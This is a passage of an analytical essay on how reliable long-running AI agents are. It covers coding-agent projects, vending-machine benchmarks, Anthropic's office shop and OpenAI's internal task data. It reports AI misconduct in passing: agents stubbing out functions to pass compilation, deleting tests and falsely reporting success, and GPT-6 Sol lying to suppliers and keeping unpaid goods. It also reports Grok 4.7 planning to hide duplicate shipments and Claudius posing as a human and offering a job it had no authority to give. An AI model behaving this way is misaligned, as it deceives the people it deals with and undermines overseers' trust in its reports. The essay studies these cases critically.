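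A model that is usually right has many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose it starts at 95 percent accuracy, and a review fixes 40 percent of its wrong answers but spoils 5 percent of its right ones. It gains 2 points and loses almost 5, ending at about 92 percent. At that starting accuracy, a review helps only if the model is more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. An external check removes most of the loss, because the model revises only the work that failed the check.

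Reasoning models changed this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had begun to stop and re-examine its own steps, without any examples of how to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models without this kind of training. When an error they could correct in a user's message appeared in their own answer, they missed it about 64 percent of the time on average. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap between the two cases, so the models could correct these errors but often didn't.

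The agents that Duan and colleagues followed recovered from about half of all their errors. They could see how the software responded to each action, so they weren't relying on introspection alone. By the formula above, that recovery rate only doubles the even-odds point. A test suite that catches nearly every error would help far more.

### The Bun port and its million existing checks

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving a large program from one programming language to another. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes agents writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports on agents that wrote a web browser. Sumner and Carlini work at Anthropic and Lin at Cursor, so all three had an interest in the agents doing well.

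| | Bun port | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days | 2 weeks | About a week (longest run) |
| Agents at once | Up to 64 | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak |
| Cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | Not published |
| Human role during the work | One engineer read output and changed the agents' instructions | One researcher wrote and improved the tests | None, except the option to stop the run |
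| Main checks | Existing tests, Rust's compiler, reviewing agents | Test suites, comparison with another compiler | Rust's compiler, web standards, screenshots |
| Result | In use in a commercial product | Builds Linux, with errors in some other programs | Displays some real web pages |

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been causing crashes. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

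The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026 and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in about 50 automated workflows. Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three files. In the main workflows, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections.

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors but would have freed memory while another library was still using it. This arrangement might help because, as Tsui's results suggest, a model may notice an error in someone else's text that it would overlook in its own. But the reviewers were copies of the same model, so they could still miss the same errors.

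After the first translation, nothing worked. The agents then worked through the compiler errors, which numbered about 16,000 at one point. Once the program ran, they moved on to the failing tests. In the first two days of full testing, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

This was a supervised project. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems, and changed their instructions when he found one:

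- Two minutes into the main translation, agents began using Git commands that set aside or discard changes, and interfered with one another's work. Sumner banned the commands. Going back to a saved state is a good way for one agent to recover, but it is dangerous when many agents share a copy of the code.
- When the goal was to make the code compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

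The agents also worked through most nights, so they may have gone unwatched for hours at a time.

Before accepting the port, Sumner required it to pass every existing test on all six platforms. On Linux that meant nearly 1.4 million checks. He confirmed that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

By July, users and developers had still found 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one case, a placeholder that an agent had left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Another fault appeared only in the version released to users. Rust removes certain checks from that version, and the agent had put a necessary operation inside one of those checks.

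Nineteen faults in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000 lines. If we treat each line as a step, an agent with that rate of lasting errors would have an even chance of porting about 19,500 lines without a fault, and almost no chance of porting all of Bun without one. The port succeeded because it didn't have to be flawless. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used it since June. Willison (2026), a software blogger, found the version number of the unreleased Bun in his copy of Claude Code.

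The low fault rate also depended on earlier work that the $165,000 doesn't cover. People had built up Bun's tests over years and written them in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. A new product has no earlier version that defines correct behavior.

### The C compiler and its hidden errors

Nicholas Carlini assigned 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler. Each copy ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one finished, for nearly 2,000 sessions across all copies. The agents chose their own tasks and marked them as taken in a shared folder. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by killing the program that ran it, but the project continued.

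According to the project's documentation, *Claude's C Compiler*, a person wrote test cases but never worked with an agent to debug anything. Carlini watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them, so he supervised the project as a whole but not the individual sessions.

Carlini's most useful check used GCC, an established C compiler. The agents had got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the agents could switch more files to GCC until they found the one causing the failure. Halving the number of possible files each time would narrow 1,000 files to one in about ten tests. The new test let different agents work on different bugs.

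The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99 percent of the tests in most test suites. But it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests, but fixes still frequently caused new faults, as we would expect when $b$ is high.

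A stronger check then found errors that the original tests missed. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that generate random C programs, describes an earlier test in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. A mistranslated program runs normally but can give wrong results. Many of the bugs involved confusing numbers that can be negative with numbers that can't.

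Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines of code and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and another good compiler for comparison. After Codex fixed 11 bugs, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool overnight and found no mistranslations. If we treat the programs as independent random samples, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 67,000 of each tool's programs would be mistranslated.

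An agent could fix these bugs once it saw them, so they had survived mainly because the agents' original tests missed them. Regehr still had to step in once, when Codex tried to fix a faulty test case. He expects more bugs in parts of C that his tools don't cover.

### The browser and a stable rate of errors

The browser is the clearest case of an unsupervised run. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) quotes Lin as saying that nobody could steer the system once it started, only stop it. The longest run lasted about a week, but Lin and his colleagues changed the instructions and redesigned the system between runs.

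Early designs had failed. A single agent lost track of its work and declared success too soon. When 20 agents shared a file to coordinate, they spent most of their time waiting for access to it. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which planning agents divide up the work and other agents each carry out one task in their own copy of the code.

At first the system required every commit to be free of errors. A single typo could stop all the agents, and many of them would rush to fix it and get in one another's way. Lin decided to allow some errors, as long as other agents soon fixed them. He says the error rate stayed small and constant, as we would expect when agents repair errors about as fast as they make them.

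But a constant number of errors can leave the program broken nearly all the time. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, close to the reported peak, 2 percent of them break something, and each break lasts 15 minutes. On average, five breaks are unfixed at any moment, however long the run lasts. If breaks occur at random, the code is free of them only 0.7 percent of the time ($e^{-5}$).

Two days after Cursor's announcement, an outside tester, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had therefore published the code without the final clean-up that Lin later said such a system needs. The browser may still have worked earlier, because at 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits would span only six minutes.

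A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page. All three were usable but a little slow, and JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still building support for it. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive had claimed only that the browser "kind of works".

Some defects, such as code that is hard to maintain, don't make any test fail. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5 percent of systems the company sees, and estimated that changes would take four times as long as in well-built code. The company sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to stress the problem. It also cites an estimate that the project would have cost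 several million dollars at list prices.

Agents can sometimes fix a project's poor structure. In a later run, they reorganised the whole project, which left it badly broken, but they had the code working again within a few days.

### Whether long runs only look successful

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) argues that most claims of success rest on "silent failing", in which an agent gets something wrong, reports success and continues, and later work builds on the mistake. He notes that agents sometimes delete failing tests or write code that returns whatever answer a test expects. He says the browser and the compiler "didn't work", and that nobody has produced corroborated evidence that agents can work reliably for long periods without supervision.

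The projects' own reports support much of this. Bun's agents replaced functions with empty stand-ins, and the compiler mistranslated programs while passing almost all of its tests. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

"Didn't work" is too harsh a verdict on the compiler. It builds a bootable Linux kernel, so it works in an important sense even if nobody should rely on it, and 11 repairs removed every error that two specialised tools could find overnight. The verdict is fairer for the browser as Cursor first published it. Bun is a reliable result from a long run, but an engineer was watching, so it doesn't refute Gorman, who expects the best arrangement to keep a person involved.

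Projects with better checks had better results. Bun had the most thorough tests and the best outcome, while the browser had the loosest checks and the worst outcome. We can't credit the tests alone, since Bun also had a newer model, closer supervision and an existing program to copy.

None of the three accounts gives the share of errors that its tests could detect, which is the most important input to the repair formula. Mutation testing, which Gorman recommends, can estimate this share. Programmers plant small faults in working code and count how many the tests catch. Agents' real mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones, so the estimate is probably too high. But if the tests miss 20 of 100 planted faults, even a perfect repairing agent can lengthen the even-odds point at most fivefold, and any further gain has to come from better tests or fewer initial mistakes.

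## Simulated and real businesses run by agents for months

An agent that runs a shop has no test suite to catch its mistakes. If it sets a price too low, the product still sells, and the mistake shows up only weeks later as a smaller profit. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI agents, studies this kind of work with simulated vending machines and real shops.

### The original Vending-Bench

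*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers on the web, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A second agent did the physical jobs, such as filling the machine. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and an economic model calculated each day's sales from prices, product variety, season and weather.

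The model could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

Each job is simple, and the simulation is forgiving. An agent that bought and sold nothing could pay the daily fee for 250 days.

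| Model or person | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

These models are long out of date, but the variation between their runs is still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs. Its average of $2,218 and worst result of $476 imply that those three runs ended with about $3,370 on average and the other two with between $476 and $500, so the overall average is a poor summary of either group. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run, and its other four failed within a few days without making a sale.

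The person had no experience with the task and spent five hours on it. They thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt no matter how many times they tried, but one run isn't enough to tell how much people's results would vary.

### How a run collapsed

Most collapses began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. Sometimes the delivery came later that day, so the second agent reported an error. The model could have solved the problem by checking again later, but it looked for some other cause and often never went back to selling.

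In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model searched for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it treated the charge as theft and wrote to the FBI. It still had $476. The software kept prompting it to continue, and it kept replying that there was no business left to run.

Other models reacted differently to the same mistake. In its worst run, o3-mini eventually began writing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

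A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash had written by message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, and it made some sales. Many runs would have ended before then. Self-conditioning may have contributed to the delay, since the model's history was full of its own statements that the business had failed. Backlund and Petersson did not test this by editing the history.

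Many failures in these runs came at the first deliveries, which probably helps explain why the results fell into two groups. If the chance of collapse were the same every day, runs would fail at many different points and their final balances would be more evenly spread. Other failures were slower. All the models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and o3-mini's net worth began to fall at around day 150 because it went long periods without restocking.

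**The collapses did not coincide with the model's memory filling up.** Backlund and Petersson compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token context window filled, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before.

With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75, so this number is weak evidence by itself. In a separate, more informative test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one, the opposite of what we would expect if its main problem were a lack of room.

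Neither result rules out forgetting as a cause. Once the context window is full, older messages drop out and the agent depends on its notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never looked one up.

### The latest Vending-Bench 2 results

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and is harder. Suppliers may overcharge the agent, send something other than what they promised, or go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for typical tasks in coding benchmarks, according to slides from an Andon Labs talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026).

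The table combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports six runs for each of the three models in its title.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
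| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

We can't compare these figures directly with the 2025 ones, because the length, rules and scoring have changed. Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly, but newer models don't always do better. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Claude Opus 5.

Agents still have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. The estimate is not based on a person playing a full year.

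An agent can also end up with a high balance without running the business properly. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In a real business, it might have to pay some of its $14,428 to suppliers or customers.

### Project Vend: a real shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices.

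In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, but Anthropic had changed much more than the model.

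| Change | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones; among the most effective changes |
| Better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost | A large help, especially the tools for researching products |
| A second agent as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
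| A third agent to design and order merchandise | Many profitable products, probably because the roles were clearly separate |
| Newer Claude models | No separate measurement |

Anthropic made these changes over several months and did not test them one at a time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped whoever ran the shop.

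Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same business to run, so it offers some separate evidence of how much the model matters. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, so a better model can make a very large difference without any new procedures or roles. I still take Anthropic's view of its procedures seriously, because they fixed a specific fault. Claudius used to quote a low price and a quick delivery without looking anything up. The required research gave it information from outside the model to check the offer against, much as a test does for a coding agent.

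The chief executive agent did not provide such a check. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive agent. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so this was another case of correlated failure. Some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, and Anthropic had to use firmer instructions to stop this.

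Several problems remained, and people had to step in each time:

- Claudius and the chief executive were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A US law of 1958 bans such contracts, as an employee pointed out.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
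- An employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius believed him and ended up announcing that a different employee had been elected to run the business.

Project Vend therefore wasn't unsupervised operation. People also stocked the shelves, and Claudius could not pay for anything without asking a person first.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, the newsroom shop started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was financially ruined.

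The serial success formula treats errors as accidents, but these customers were trying to cause them. A customer who wants a free games console needs the agent to give in only once. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 percent.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes another Claude-based agent, which runs a shop in San Francisco with two human employees, $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent alone would use up the $100,000 in a little over 13 months, so a long slump in sales could close the shop.

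### Errors that stay in the business

An agent running a shop can't take back money it has spent the way a coding agent can often restore an earlier version of its work. In one Vending-Bench 2 run that Futurism describes, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

Losing money early also makes later work harder. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini $100 at the start instead of $500, it sold far fewer items, because it had less time to find a supplier and place its first order before the daily fee used up its cash. An agent that wastes $400 in its first week is in much the same position.

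Errors can also persist in an agent's memory. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business was closed, it took each new fee as further evidence of a crime. Notes can preserve bad decisions for even longer. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, which could then guide its later decisions.

Many of the steps have no right answer to test against. In the 2025 runs, GPT-4o mini sold more items than the person (473 on average, compared with 344) but finished with less money ($582, compared with $844). Its prices were too low, though each sale would have looked like a success on its own.

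The final balance reveals such errors, but too late to correct them, and it doesn't show which decisions caused them. Chen and colleagues also found, across research on long tasks, that a single final score becomes less informative as the task gets longer. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, therefore scores separate parts of the business at each site and tracks how they change over time.

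### Whether newer models collapse less often or only later

In 2025 even the best model failed to make money in two runs out of five. The leading models on Vending-Bench 2 seem to do much better. Andon Labs reports that these models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that affected the earlier models.

We can partly check this against the published scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs. If any run had ended at or below the starting $500, the standard error would have been more than $3,700 and the standard deviation larger still, so no run can have ended that low. The same calculation rules out such a run for each of the other nine models in the leaderboard's top ten.

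This is good evidence that early collapses have become less common among the best models, but five runs are too few to show that they are rare. An agent with no collapses in five runs could still collapse up to 45 percent of the time (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). The top ten are also a selected group, because frequent collapses would lower a model's average and move it down the list.

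Good results on one simulated business don't necessarily carry over to a harder one. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a simulated start-up for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that GPT-5.5 reached $21.3 million in its best run and went bankrupt in its other two. On Vending-Bench 2, every GPT-5.5 run ended above its starting balance. Only Claude Fable 5 finished CEO-Bench above its starting capital more than once, and some of its requests in those runs went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. CEO-Bench is both longer and harder than Vending-Bench 2, so we can't tell how many of the bankruptcies were due to the extra time.

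Vending-Bench 2 stops after a simulated year, so it is still unknown whether collapse has only been postponed. If an agent had a 10 percent chance of collapsing in each simulated year, five one-year runs would all finish without a collapse 59 percent of the time, but five five-year runs would do so only 7 percent of the time. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol at $104, so the five-year runs would cost about $2,600 in total if the price per year stayed the same.

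## Reliability in real work: OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its own researchers gave to coding agents during 2026. Unlike Vending-Bench, which gives every agent the same business to run, nobody designed these tasks as a test. The success rates are much lower than METR's benchmark would lead us to expect, and many of the successes on long tasks needed a person's help.

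### How OpenAI counted successes

In September 2026 OpenAI analysed its research organisation's use of agents from January to July. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken and used an AI classifier to decide whether the agent had succeeded. The data covered most of the organisation's agent use. OpenAI counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

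OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish, which could change the result a lot. Among the tasks it kept, agents succeeded without help on 86 percent of those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If, hypothetically, the classifier could not establish the outcome of a fifth of all such tasks, the true rate could be from 69 to 89 percent, depending on how many of the unclear cases were successes.

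Agents needed much more help on longer tasks. A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the agents' success rate without help was less than half their overall success rate on tasks of this length.

OpenAI's 18 November update reports that the rate of success without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI revised its method for this comparison. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents themselves improved.

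Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures for August to October with those in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
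| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

A research project needs several of these tasks in a row. Suppose an agent has to launch a training run, monitor it, analyse the results and report them, and each step is an average task of its kind. If the four steps succeed independently at the rates in the table, the agent completes the whole sequence 11 percent of the time. If a person repairs the launch whenever it fails, that rises to 32 percent, because the agent only has to get the other three steps right.

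Researchers can't watch all this work closely. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. TechRadar reports that tasks that seem complete can also contain errors that take a person substantial work to correct.

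### Naam's estimate of 15 minutes

METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was three to four hours. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to estimate a comparable figure of only about 15 minutes for tasks that agents completed without help over the first seven months of 2026. Results for July alone were similar.

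He also compared this with two higher figures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and as a rule of thumb, METR's horizon doubles with every five points. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 11 hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, also predicted about 11 hours for July 2026.

In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* added data that Google DeepMind had released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He put the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests, or from faults in the agents' tools. He calculated that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argued that the gap was widening, because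 OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

A logistic curve of the kind METR uses shows how the 80 percent horizon could grow so slowly while success on long tasks doubled or more. The lower half of this table comes from drawing such a curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

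| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on the curve | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon on the curve | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50 percent horizon more than doubled, at a rate of about one doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon barely changed, because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. Agents improved greatly on tasks they had usually failed, but the tasks they could do reliably were still short.

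This calculation is rough because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 14 percent instead of 13, that month's 80 percent horizon would have been about 9 minutes and would have nearly doubled by October. So the evidence that the horizon was short in October is stronger than the evidence that it barely grew. Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes uses more of OpenAI's data, but it matches the curve closely partly by luck, because only his figure includes the adjustment for faulty tasks.

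### Why the horizon is so much shorter than METR's

Part of the difference comes from what Naam compares. The 33-fold gap is between real work and an extrapolation for newer models rather than a METR measurement. A 15-minute horizon is 12 to 16 times shorter than the three to four hours for Mythos Preview, but even that compares an Anthropic model with whatever mixture of models OpenAI's researchers were using.

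The two sources may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the work, a task listed at 15 minutes could take one of METR's testers two and a half hours. A tenfold difference alone would explain most of the 12-to-16-fold gap, though not the 33-fold one.

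Missing context makes a task harder for an agent, as well as affecting how long it takes. METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them. But a researcher may ask an agent to rerun yesterday's experiment with a better setting, and leave it to find out which experiment and setting they mean and what counts as better. An agent that guesses wrong at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still fail.

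METR's tasks also have to be ones that a program can score, while OpenAI's researchers can give agents work where success is partly a matter of judgment. But the researchers choose what to delegate, and presumably keep some of the work they expect an agent to do badly. Success rates on a random sample of research work could therefore be even lower.

METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR's programs apply a fixed test and its staff look for cheating, whereas OpenAI's classifier infers from the available evidence whether an agent did what the researcher wanted. The classifier could mistake a confident final message for a success, or count a task as failed because the researcher changed their mind. We would need people to grade a sample of the same tasks to know which mistake is more common.

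Finally, nobody can help an agent in METR's tests, but a researcher at OpenAI may step in during a run that would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI's rate of success without intervention can therefore understate how often agents would succeed if left alone. Of 100 four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, agents completed 35 without intervention. If researchers stepped in on 40 of the others, and the agents would have finished 10 of those alone, the agents' success rate when left alone would be 45 percent.

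Impossible tasks would have a similar effect. If a tenth of the tasks at every length were impossible, an agent that completed 80 percent of the possible ones would have a measured success rate of 72 percent. Correcting for this would double the 80 percent horizon on the October curve, from 16 minutes to about 32. That is a large difference for anyone planning work around these agents, but most of the 33-fold gap would remain, which supports Naam's view that such corrections don't change his conclusion.

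### Replies to Naam

Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* expected real work to be harder than benchmarks, and that exponential growth soon makes up for large differences. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, agents would close it in about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months, or three years at one every seven months. His argument therefore depends on the gap widening. The evidence for that covers less than a year, during which the researchers may also have been giving agents harder tasks.

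Other replies address what the short horizon implies. Naam argues more broadly that AI is not close to improving itself in a runaway loop, because an agent would have to complete many research tasks in sequence over weeks or months. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), contrasts his argument with a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

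Research can speed up even while the 80 percent horizon is only minutes long, because an agent that needs a researcher's help several times a day can still save that researcher a lot of time. METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but as The Rundown AI points out, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

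Noahpinion also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from doing sums unreliably in 2023 to solving major open problems. He argues that models improve fastest where they can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research allows this.

That is plausible for work such as making a program run faster. But OpenAI's interviewees complained about agents' research judgment, which is hard to check. Mistakes can also get past the checks in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

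The dispute is unlikely to end soon. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

### When people step in

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which it reports rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, so this share is not a success rate. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

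Naam observes that Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90 percent of research tasks, but that the company's chart shows none that AI completed autonomously. An agent that stops for approval before an irreversible step gives a person the chance to catch an error while it can still be corrected.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a person. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, but they interrupted it in about 9 percent of stretches, compared with 5 percent for new users.

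Experienced users' higher rate of interruption doesn't mean the agent worked worse for them. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Longer stretches of work are also weak evidence of reliability, because users may be setting longer tasks or paying less attention.

An agent that never needs help may still produce results that nobody accepts. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a question from an unfinished paper. The agent writes the code and runs every experiment on its own, but the researcher rejects the result because the experiments don't answer the question.

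A program that checked only whether the experiments ran would score this work as a success. Counting interruptions would not reveal the failure either, since nobody stepped in. Only someone who knows the research question well would notice it.

### Reliability apart from average success

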